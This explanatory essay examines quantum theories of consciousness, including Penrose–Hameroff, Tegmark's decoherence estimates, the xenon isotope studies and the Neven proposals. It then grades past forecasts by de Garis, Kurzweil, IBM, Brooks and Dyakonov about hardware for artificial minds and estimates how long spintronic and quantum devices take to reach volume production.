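The physicist Roger Penrose based his argument that the mind needs quantum physics on mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel had shown that, for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, we can write a statement that in effect means "these rules can't prove this statement". The rules can't prove it, so it is true. Penrose argued in 1989 that a mathematician can see that the statement is true while a computer following the rules can't prove it, so human understanding must involve something that no computer can reproduce.

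The argument has persuaded few logicians. The usual objection is that we know the statement is true only if we know the rules are consistent. A mathematician may have no way of knowing whether the rules that describe her own brain are consistent, and because she makes mistakes, they may not be.

Even if Penrose is right, his theory doesn't help the case for quantum computers. A Turing machine can reproduce everything in ordinary quantum mechanics except the random outcomes, for which dice would do. Penrose therefore needed new physics. He proposed that a mass in two places at once creates two slightly different shapes of space and time, and that this arrangement is unstable. It collapses to a single shape after a time of about

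t = ħ/E

where E measures the gravitational difference between the two arrangements. He thought that this collapse might be the non-computable step. A standard quantum computer has no use for it, and its error correction would treat a spontaneous collapse as a fault.

Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff placed the process in microtubules, hollow tubes about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. The tubes are made of tubulin, a protein that can switch between shapes. In the theory, many tubulins enter a joint superposition and perform a quantum computation, and the collapse of the superposition is a moment of consciousness. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, gives a collapse time of half a second for a billion tubulins. About 1,000 neurons would supply that many if a tenth of their tubulin took part.

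The formula gives an energy of 2 × 10^-34 joules for half a second. The thermal energy of a single molecule at body temperature is about 20 trillion times larger. Gravity could therefore end the superposition only if the tubulins were almost perfectly isolated from everything else.

### How long a superposition lasts in the brain

A superposition of two positions stops having observable quantum effects once something in the surroundings carries away information about the position. This is called decoherence, and a single collision with a water molecule can cause it. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how quickly it happens in neurons and microtubules.

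When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have all those ions on both sides at once, about 10 nanometres apart. A collision fixes an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres, so a single collision would end the superposition. Each ion collides roughly every 10^-14 seconds, so with a million ions the first collision comes after about 10^-20 seconds. Firing takes at least 10^-4 seconds, so the superposition would end long before the neuron finished firing.

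For microtubules, Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance, or kink, travelling along the tube, in a superposition of two positions. His formula for the time before a nearby ion destroys it is

τ ≈ a³ × √(mkT) ÷ (N × g × q² × s)

where a is the distance to the ion, m its mass, kT the thermal energy, N the number of charges in the kink, g the constant for electric forces, q the charge of one ion and s the distance between the two positions. With a = 26 nanometres, s = 24 nanometres and N = 1,000, a sodium ion gives 4 × 10^-14 seconds, or 10^-13 to the nearest power of ten. The kink needs about 5 × 10^-7 seconds to cross even a short tube.

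Hagan and colleagues accept the result for neurons, but reply that their theory contains no such kink. It requires the atomic nuclei in each tubulin to shift by only about their own diameter, a few femtometres (10^-15 metres). This makes s about ten million times smaller and τ ten million times longer. They also treat tubulin as a pair of opposite charges, whose effects partly cancel, and account for water weakening electric forces. Together, these changes give a τ of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds.

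They suggest that ordered water and a gel of the protein actin isolate bundles of microtubules from the rest of the cell, which would bring the coherence time closer to what the theory needs. They estimate that coherence could last 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds if the nearest disturbing ion is ten times farther away. They compare the energy that cells supply to this process with the energy that keeps a laser working at room temperature. But a laser only has to keep its light waves in step, which is much easier than preserving a superposition of many proteins.

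| Estimate | What is in superposition | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron firing and not firing | 10^-20 to 10^-19 |
| Tegmark | A kink in two places 24 nanometres apart | 10^-13 |
| Hagan and colleagues | Nuclei displaced by a few femtometres | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| Hagan and colleagues, with gel | The same, with better isolation | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |
| Penrose and Hameroff's requirement | A billion tubulins | 0.5 |

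In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber checked both sides' calculations and got a decoherence time of about 10^-10 seconds when they kept tubulin's paired charges but used distances like Tegmark's. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how far apart the parts of the superposition are. Hagan and colleagues can fairly test their theory using the distance it specifies, but nobody has shown that tubulins enter such a superposition or that the gel protects them as the theory requires.

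Hagan and colleagues also object that Tegmark's formula predicts faster decoherence at lower temperatures, contrary to experience. Rosa and Faber answer that the formula fails only when the ion's quantum spread is larger than its distance from the microtubule. At body temperature the spread is about 0.008 nanometres and the distance is 26 nanometres. The two would be equal at about 30 millionths of a degree above absolute zero, according to the same formula for the spread, so the objection doesn't apply to brains.

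Rosa and Faber conclude that Penrose and Hameroff's theory is incompatible with decoherence, but suggest that decoherence might produce consciousness. The physicist Henry Stapp also gave decoherence a constructive role in a reply to Tegmark under the same title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). He stressed that his theory relies on different quantum effects from those used in quantum computation. So even if Stapp is right, a quantum computer may have no particular connection with consciousness.

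### A version without gravity

*Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (Neven, Zalcman and colleagues, 2024) removes gravity from Penrose's idea and proposes that experience arises when a superposition forms, rather than when it collapses. Under this proposal, three qubits that change from 000 to 111 experience nothing, while three that change from 000 to a superposition of 100, 010 and 001 experience one of those three states. Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory.

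One objection to Penrose's version is that it could allow messages faster than light. Suppose two people far apart each hold one of a pair of entangled qubits. If measuring one qubit immediately caused an experience in both, a series of measurements could send the distant qubit a message in Morse code. If only the first qubit to be measured had the experience, observers moving at different speeds could disagree about which one that was.

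Tegmark's calculation doesn't directly refute this version, because superpositions keep forming in the brain, however briefly they last. They also form in all other matter, including silicon chips. Neven and colleagues accept that very simple systems may have very simple experiences, and use entanglement to explain why a person's experience is unified. But decoherence is entanglement with the surroundings, so entanglement would seem to join a neuron to the water around it as well as to other neurons. Neven and colleagues suggest measures that might identify where one mind ends, but haven't shown that these single out a brain.

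### Experiments since

*Anesthesia study unlocks clues about the nature of consciousness* (Schmeidel, 2024) describes a test in which Mike Wiest and his students at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, before an anaesthetic gas. The treated rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia. However, neurons also use microtubules to transport materials, so the result is consistent with both ordinary biology and a quantum theory.

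In 2022 two researchers in Dublin used MRI to look for signs of entanglement in human brains and found bursts of signal in time with the heartbeat. According to *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, the bursts reportedly varied with wakefulness, but the samples were limited, and blood flow or diffusion might explain the bursts.

The most striking result involves xenon, an inert gas that works as an anaesthetic. Its isotopes are chemically almost identical, but two of them have nuclear spin and the others have none. *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018) reports an experiment on 80 male mice, divided into four groups, one for each isotope tested. All the mice also received 0.5 percent isoflurane, another anaesthetic. The researchers measured the xenon concentration at which half the animals stopped righting themselves.

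| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Xenon needed |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15 ± 4% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16 ± 5% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7% |

The xenon isotopes with nuclear spin were about 30 percent less potent. *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* suggests that xenon-129 may take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract its own anesthetic effect. But if the ± figures are standard errors, averaging the isotopes in pairs gives a difference of 7 ± 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The paper also gives values of 70 to 105 percent for xenon without isoflurane. These can't all be direct measurements at normal pressure, because no gas mixture can be 105 percent xenon. They are all about 4.6 times the values in the table, so they look like calculations from the same data and add little independent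 support.

Neven and colleagues also want the result repeated. They planned to test the isotopes on fruit flies and on brain organoids, which are clumps of human nerve tissue 2 to 3 millimetres across with about 100,000 neurons. In 2026 Spiropulu and Neven reported early, unpublished data in which the isotopes differed in potency. They wrote that this, if confirmed, would be strong evidence that theories of anaesthesia, or of consciousness more generally, need to consider quantum processes.

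That is reasonable for anaesthesia but much less so for consciousness. Teper, Perz and colleagues (2026), in *Xenon and modern anesthesiology*, attribute xenon's effect largely to its blocking of NMDA receptors, proteins that nerve cells use to signal to one another. Nuclear spin might change how easily xenon reaches its targets. One proposal is that isotopes with and without spin pass at different rates through biological material, whose molecules mostly have a single handedness. The drug's action would then depend on spin without consciousness being a quantum process, just as a magnetic memory chip depends on spin but stores ordinary bits.

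### Experience and ability

Spiropulu and Neven argue that if quantum processes give rise to consciousness and free will, only AI with access to quantum computing could expand human consciousness and allow people to transcend their biological origins. According to Schmeidel, most researchers favour classical explanations of consciousness. Penrose and Hameroff's theory could satisfy Spiropulu and Neven's condition without supporting their conclusion, because it relies on new physics that an ordinary quantum computer lacks.

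To test the idea directly, Neven and colleagues propose entangling a person's brain with a quantum computer and asking whether the person's experience becomes richer. Connecting ten qubits would multiply the number of independent states available to the combined system by 1,024. The link might also stimulate the brain in an ordinary way, so the experimenters would need to switch off the entanglement at times without telling the person. They would also have to find a part of the brain that stays coherent long enough to connect, which brings back the problem Tegmark raised. Neven and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is far beyond present technology.

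They conclude that "Turing machines have become intelligent but may never become conscious". On this view, a data centre like Colossus 2 could run a system that outperforms people at every intellectual task without feeling anything. A perfect copy of someone's brain in ordinary software might talk and act like the original but have no experiences. That lack of experience would matter greatly for how we should treat such machines, and for anyone hoping to survive as software, but it wouldn't make the machines less capable.

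Penrose's argument implies a difference in ability between people and ordinary computers, because he thinks human understanding goes beyond computation. Systems on ordinary chips already write software and solve competition mathematics problems. Their successes don't rule out such a difference, since some other task might reveal it. But supporters of the argument have yet to identify a practical task that people can do and ordinary computers never could.

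Neven and colleagues also suggest that forming a superposition may give an organism some choice over what it experiences next. They note that behaviour that keeps us alive tends to feel pleasant, and argue that there would be no reason for this link to evolve if our actions were predetermined or random. However, if a feeling is a brain process that affects behaviour, evolution can select for it even in a deterministic animal.

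One proposal is to link a brain to qubits and test whether pleasant outcomes occur more often than unpleasant ones. If pleasant outcomes occurred more often than quantum mechanics predicts, the result would overturn the standard theory that the rest of the proposal relies on. If they occurred as often as predicted, an ordinary computer with a random number generator could in principle make choices with the same probabilities.

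## Dated forecasts and how long new hardware takes

Many forecasts about hardware for artificial minds had dates that have now passed, so anyone can check whether they were right, even though experiments may never settle the argument about consciousness.

### De Garis's billion neurons and one bit per atom

In February 2001 de Garis was at the Starlab laboratory in Brussels, building what he called the world's first artificial brain, with nearly 100 million neurons. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he expected the next version, with a billion neurons, in about four years. Starlab went bankrupt that June. By 2008 he was directing a four-year project in China to build a brain from 15,000 small networks, on a budget of 3 million yuan (roughly $400,000). Intel's Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons, dates from 2024, about 19 years after his target.

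He also wrote in 2001 that "hundreds of trillions of dollars a year worldwide" would go to brain-based computing within 10 to 20 years. World economic output in 2021 was a little under $100 trillion, so this could not have come true. Even if he meant billions, he was too early, since Nvidia's data-centre sales, most of them for AI, were about $11 billion in the financial year that covered most of 2021.

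De Garis's forecast of one bit per atom by about 2020 was half right. An IBM experiment stored a bit on a single holmium atom in 2017, but de Garis took the forecast to mean that a hand-held object would store a trillion trillion bits. The largest drives of 2020 held about 100 terabytes, or 8 × 10^14 bits, which is less than a billionth of that. Closing the gap would take 30 doublings, or until about 2080 at one doubling every two years.

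His version of Moore's law was part of the trouble. In 2001 he wrote that the size of components halves roughly every year. At that rate, the 130-nanometre features of 2001 would have reached the width of an atom by 2010. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, their width halves only every four years, and they would reach the width of an atom in about 2037.

De Garis's forecast about public opinion was more accurate. He bet that the debate about building such machines would be on everyone's mind "within a few years", though it took about two decades.

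### Kurzweil's price for a brain

Kurzweil gave prices, so his forecasts are easier to check. In 1999 he wrote that by 2019 a $4,000 computer would match the human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, marked this as a failure by comparing it with an Apple desktop computer. Graphics cards are a fairer test. Adjusted for inflation, $4,000 was about $6,000 in 2019, enough for five Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards but not the rest of the computer. Their combined peak was about 1.1 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so Kurzweil's forecast was about 18 times too high. For 32-bit arithmetic, it was about 300 times too high.

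In an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he fitted a curve to twentieth-century computers. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, 6 × 3.4^1.23 − 11 is about 16, so S is about 10^16, his revised figure for one brain. Nvidia's best consumer card that year, the RTX 4090, cost $1,600, close to $1,000 in 2005 money, and peaked at 6.6 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, about one-fifteenth of that figure. By then the curve doubles about every 11 months. If cards instead double their speed per dollar every two years, they will reach his figure around 2031.

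This grade depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. By Carlsmith's middle figure of 10^15, the 2023 card was already within a factor of two of a brain. But Kurzweil also gave 10^19 for a simulation that includes the important details of every neuron and connection, and by that figure the card was 15,000 times too slow.

Kurzweil's forecasts also differ between sources. Computerwoche's list of them includes the forecast that $1,000 will buy 10^19 calculations per second in 2030, equivalent to a thousand brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* cites a page of the 2005 book that gives only 10^17 for the early 2030s. The curve gives about 3 × 10^18 for 2030. Because the forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred, one of them is likely to appear accurate. Computerwoche's list also includes the forecast that computers would simulate the entire human brain by 2025, but no simulation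 had reproduced the whole brain's behaviour by then.

Kurzweil was further off about the kind of hardware. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he wrote that Moore's law would "die a dignified death no later than the year 2019" and that a new technology would then take over. Chipmakers were still shrinking silicon transistors in 2026, though more slowly, and AI companies still relied on silicon. Much of the gain in speed came from using less precise arithmetic and running thousands of calculations at once.

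Kurzweil also expected electronic memory to have fully replaced rotating disks by 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), people graded his forecasts, and only one other forecast produced more disagreement. Many laptops no longer had a hard disk by 2019, but manufacturers still shipped more than 300 million that year, so the replacement was not complete. Those disks read data with magnetic tunnel junctions, which are spintronic devices, so spintronics helped keep hard disks in use.

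### Five years from the mainstream

American government advisers set an early target for quantum computers in a roadmap of 2002 to 2004. The sceptical physicist Mikhail Dyakonov mocked it in *Prospects for quantum computing* (2014), pointing out that the target was 50 qubits by 2012, while experiments still used fewer than 10.

Companies' forecasts became common a few years later. IBM's appeared in Fortune (2017), insideHPC's *Today, Quantum Computing is a Researcher's Playground* (2018), TechSpot's *IBM VP says quantum computer commercialization coming in next 3-5 years* and Inside Quantum Technology's *IBM Exec Predicts Quantum Computers Will Become Mainstream in Five Years* (2019). Axios' *Quantum computing edges toward mainstream* (2018) reported an expert panel's view. The Next Web's *The promise of quantum computing supremacy is bunk* (2018) responded to Google's forecast of "quantum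 supremacy", a calculation that no ordinary computer could match.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government advisers, 2002–2004 | 50 qubits | 2012 | IBM announced 50 in November 2017 |
| IBM, 2017 | "a direct path to the 50-qubit range", and sales over the cloud "within the next few years" | About 2020 | Met, with 53 qubits on the cloud in 2019 |
| IBM, 2018 | "In five years, it will be mainstream" | 2023 | Missed |
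| Expert panel, 2018 | Some important real-world applications | 2023 | Missed, or at best arguable |
| Google, 2018 | Supremacy possibly within a few months | 2018 | Google claimed it in October 2019 |
| IBM, 2019 | Commercial use in three to five years | 2022–2024 | Customers pay for access, mostly for research |
| IBM, 2019 | Mainstream use, with batteries lasting "a thousand times longer" | 2024 | Missed |

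IBM forecast the number of qubits well but their usefulness badly. TechSpot calculated that IBM's goal of doubling the speed of its quantum computers every year meant 40 qubits by 2020. IBM had 65 that year and 1,121 by the end of 2023, but a company can add qubits without making them reliable.

A writer for The Next Web was wrong that quantum supremacy was "forever away", but right that the test would be narrow and specially constructed. Google's processor sampled random numbers from a circuit with no practical purpose. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for the same job, but in 2022 a Chinese group did it in 15 hours on 512 graphics chips.

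In a 2018 essay for IEEE Spectrum, Dyakonov complained that for two decades experts had been predicting useful quantum computers in 5 to 10 years, or 20 to 30. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2018) doubted this, asking which expert had said 5 to 10 years in 1998 and whether anyone had collected a list. The table supports Dyakonov's complaint for the late 2010s but contains no such forecasts from the 1990s.

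### From the laboratory to the factory

The time similar devices have taken is a better guide than forecasts. In 1988 two groups in Europe discovered giant magnetoresistance, a large change in a metal stack's resistance when its magnetic layers change direction. Chen and colleagues date the first disk-drive heads based on it to 1997, and credit this sensor with a 10,000-fold increase in disk capacity. Tunnel junctions that worked at room temperature came in 1995. They replaced the earlier sensors in disk heads in about 2007, but did not become a mainstream product of chip foundries, as MRAM, until about 2019.

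Quantum error correction has taken longer. Peter Shor published his paper on computing with faulty quantum parts in 1996 (cited in *State of the art and prospects for quantum computing*, 2012). The first clear success with the surface code came on Google's Willow chip in 2024, and nobody yet mass-produces an error-corrected machine.

| Technology | Start | Volume production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
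| Giant magnetoresistance in disk heads | 1988 | 1997 | 9 |
| Tunnel junctions in disk heads | 1995 | About 2007 | 12 |
| Tunnel junctions in foundry MRAM | 1995 | About 2019 | 24 |
| Quantum error correction | 1996 (theory) | None by 2026 | More than 30 |

The median of the four intervals is 18 years, halfway between 12 and 24. If the cases were chosen at random, each would have an even chance of falling above or below the true median, so the chance of all four falling on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)^4, or one in eight. The true median would therefore have an 87.5 percent chance of lying between the shortest and longest intervals. Even under these generous assumptions, that range runs from 9 years to more than 30.

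The cases aren't a random sample, either. Three involve closely related magnetic devices that are on the list because they succeeded. In 1990 Supriyo Datta and Biswajit Das proposed a transistor controlled by spin, and in 2003 theorists proposed the persistent spin helix, but neither has led to a product. Adding such cases would lengthen the typical interval, so 18 years is more likely to be too short than too long.

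Disk heads probably arrived sooner than MRAM because a drive needs only a few of them, and manufacturers could make them separately from the rest of the electronics. MRAM needs millions of junctions on the same chip as the transistors, and the junctions have to survive around 400 °C in later manufacturing steps. A magnetic chip for neural networks has the same difficulties, though its makers can now use MRAM production lines.

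If volume production follows Samsung's 2022 magnetic array by 9 to 24 years, it would arrive between 2031 and 2046. The same interval counted from Willow in 2024 gives 2033 to 2048 for error-corrected quantum computers. These dates are for products that sell, which could still be very far from a mind.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, expects longer delays. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer still. He rode in a self-driving taxi in San Francisco in 2026, 39 years after he first heard a talk about a car driving itself near Munich. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he adds that one of his own research contributions, to a field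 now central to drones and mobile robots, took 30 years to start becoming practical.

### Brooks on machine minds

In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), several researchers and writers predicted when computers would be as capable as the brain, but none tied a date to spintronic or quantum hardware. Kurzweil said 2029. The psychologist Gary Marcus expected computers to read and reason as fluently as people in 20 to 50 years. The economist Robin Hanson predicted about a century if researchers manage to emulate brains, and two to four centuries otherwise. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, said "soon", because computing had been getting ten times cheaper every five years.

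Brooks changed the question to when machines would be recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans, and answered that it would take "well over 100 years". Nine years later, his forecast for intelligence looks too pessimistic. Systems running on ordinary chips write software and solve competition mathematics problems, though they still lack many human abilities, especially physical ones. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so a machine could outperform people at every task without proving him wrong.

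Brooks's other forecasts have done better. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already written the key paper. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts this prediction as correct because researchers generally accepted large language models as the next big thing in 2023, and the paper behind them appeared in 2017. He admits he had no idea it would be language models. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he still expects no AI with an ongoing existence like a mouse's before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048, and no robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does before 2050.

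Brooks often predicts only that something won't happen before a certain year. Such a forecast comes true whenever a project is late, and most ambitious projects are. He also has a category for achievements that look like what he doubted but fall short of what people were promised, such as driverless taxis that still need remote staff. The distinction is reasonable, but he decides for himself when it applies. His record is therefore good evidence that physical products take a long time, but weaker evidence about what a trained network will be able to do.

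Brooks is also sceptical of general-purpose quantum computers. The largest number they had factored grew from 4 bits in 2001 to 35 bits in 2024. Ordinary computers with about 2,000 graphics chips factored a 39-bit number by simulating a quantum computer. He says it could take another 500 years at this pace to threaten the smallest encryption keys in use, which have 1,024 bits. His figures imply more than 700 years, because the record grew by about 1.35 bits a year (31 bits in 23 years) and 989 bits remain.

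Neither number is very useful as a forecast. A quantum computer can factor only tiny numbers without error correction, but one with enough good logical qubits could go straight to very large ones, since doubling the length of the number takes only about eight times as many operations. Progress could therefore look negligible for decades and then come suddenly. Brooks doubts that new methods of error correction will reach production at scale by 2036, and IBM's plans for 2029 will be an early test of that view.

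### Dyakonov on spins and qubits

Dyakonov helped found the physics that spintronics relies on. In 1971 he and Vladimir Perel predicted that an electric current can line up electron spins near the surface of a material. Experimenters first observed this effect, now called the spin Hall effect, in 2004. It is one of the main sources of the spin current that writes bits in the newest kind of MRAM.

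Yet that same year, Dyakonov wrote in *Spintronics?* that he saw no sign of a coming spintronic revolution. He considered only devices that create and control unusual spin arrangements in semiconductors, and set aside giant magnetoresistance, which already had important uses. He argued that such arrangements are fragile and that the spins that last longest tend to be the hardest to control. He added that even a working Datta–Das transistor would only do what ordinary transistors already did.

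Dyakonov has been right for 22 years about the devices he discussed. For example, the IBM and ETH Zurich experiment behind the 2012 blog post kept spins in order for about a nanosecond at 40 kelvin. But he was a less useful guide to spintronics as a whole. The 2000 paper *Issues, Concepts, and Challenges in Spintronics* listed spin transistors, new memory devices and perhaps quantum computing as possible results. The memory became a product because engineers used metal magnets, whose spins hold one another in place.

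His argument against quantum computing is about control. A thousand qubits have 2^1000 amplitudes, or about 10^300, and no continuous quantity can have an exact value. He therefore asked how precisely engineers would have to carry out each step, and said nobody had told them. Bernstein said it was easy to disprove the claim that no one had analysed this.

Fred Chong, Ken Brown and Yongshan Ding gave a fuller answer on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. A quantum computer applies a few kinds of operation to one or two qubits at a time instead of setting each amplitude separately, and its error checks turn each small continuous error into either a complete flip or no error.

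For example, suppose a bad pulse slightly rotates one of the three qubits in a simple error-correcting code. The joint state is now mostly unflipped, with an amplitude of cos 0.1, and slightly flipped, with an amplitude of sin 0.1. The code's checks force it into one or the other. With 99 percent probability (cos² 0.1), the result is no flip, and the error is gone. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, the result is a full flip, which the computer can undo.

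Later experiments support this answer. In 2014 Dyakonov called the difficulties of going from 5 qubits to 50 "hardly surmountable", and IBM announced a 50-qubit processor three years later. He also doubted that engineers could time gates accurately enough, because each qubit's phase rotates at its own rate. The Willow and Helios processors now each control about 100 qubits accurately enough for error correction to reduce errors.

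Dyakonov's proposed tests are still useful. One was to store a single qubit 100 or 1,000 times longer than it would survive without correction. Willow's logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as its best physical one. If each increase of two in code distance keeps dividing the error rate by 2.14, reaching 100 times would take five more such increases, for a total of 577 physical qubits. Dyakonov also asked for the full list of operations, so that anyone could check the method on a personal computer. In 2021, Craig Gidney of Google released Stim, a program that largely allows this, although it simulates random flips and not the small continuous errors that worried Dyakonov.

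Another test was to factor 15 with error correction and the full version of Shor's algorithm. In Proctor and colleagues' tests, error-corrected qubits completed only 40 operations, far too few for this. Dyakonov's central forecast, that useful quantum computers won't arrive "in any foreseeable future", therefore still stands, though several of his reasons for it no longer hold.

The supporters have also made wrong forecasts. Chong and his colleagues thought that machines with 100 to 1,000 qubits would probably run some applications without error correction, but such machines have yet to show a clear practical benefit.

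### Whether AI and demand will shorten the wait

Past intervals may be a poor guide if AI speeds up research. A reader of Brooks's essay suggested that generative AI might shorten 20 to 50 years to 10. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had also made in all his other examples.

AI already does some of the work of developing new hardware. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit, a neural network that interprets error checks from quantum computers, made 6 percent fewer errors than the most accurate earlier method on data from Google's Sycamore chip, though it was too slow to keep up with a running machine. In 2025, the company's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips.

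However, AI can't speed up every stage equally. A batch of chips usually spends months in the factory, and engineers then have to test whether the devices wear out. Suppose design and analysis had taken half of MRAM's 24 years, and AI had made that work ten times faster. The total would have fallen to 12 + 1.2 = 13.2 years. If design and analysis had taken only a fifth of the time, the total would have fallen to 19.7 years.

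Faster research also improves silicon chips, as AlphaEvolve's circuit shows. If an AI running on silicon can do most of the work of inventing magnetic or quantum hardware, a very capable artificial mind will already exist without needing that hardware.

Demand for efficient chips is a stronger reason to expect quick adoption. The record capacity of a single AI data centre has been doubling every seven months, and disk makers showed how quickly an industry can adopt a device that solves a pressing problem. But a new device has to beat the silicon of its launch year. If silicon doubled its efficiency every three years, it would be 64 times as efficient after 18 years, well ahead of a magnetic chip ten times as efficient as today's silicon. If silicon is as close to its efficiency limit as Katti and colleagues argue, it can improve only about fourfold, and the same magnetic chip would still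 be more efficient.

### When either technology could run large AI models

IBM's Starling quantum computer, planned for 2029, would run programs of up to 100 million operations. If loading a weight takes one operation, which is optimistic, a program could load at most 100 million weights once, with no operations left for computing. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, had about 60 million weights. Even if the limit on operations then doubled every year, quantum computers could not load a trillion weights once until about 2042.

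Brooks doesn't expect quantum computers to be used this way. He predicts that the successful ones of the next decade will directly imitate physical systems and will mostly affect materials and physics. *Quantum Computing* (2019), an overview of the field, estimated that more than 99 percent of a quantum computer's work would go to error correction. Better error-correcting codes may reduce that share.

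Magnetic chips are closer to running large models, because they can already run small networks. Their main limit is memory. An H100 has about 600 times the capacity of a one-gigabit MRAM chip, a gap of a little over nine doublings. At one doubling every two years from 2026, a single MRAM chip would match the H100's memory in about 2044. Designers could reach that capacity sooner by stacking chips, as they already do with ordinary memory.

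Brooks also expects research groups to try neural hardware that goes well beyond today's simple artificial neurons. He predicts several candidates by 2036 but no clear winner.
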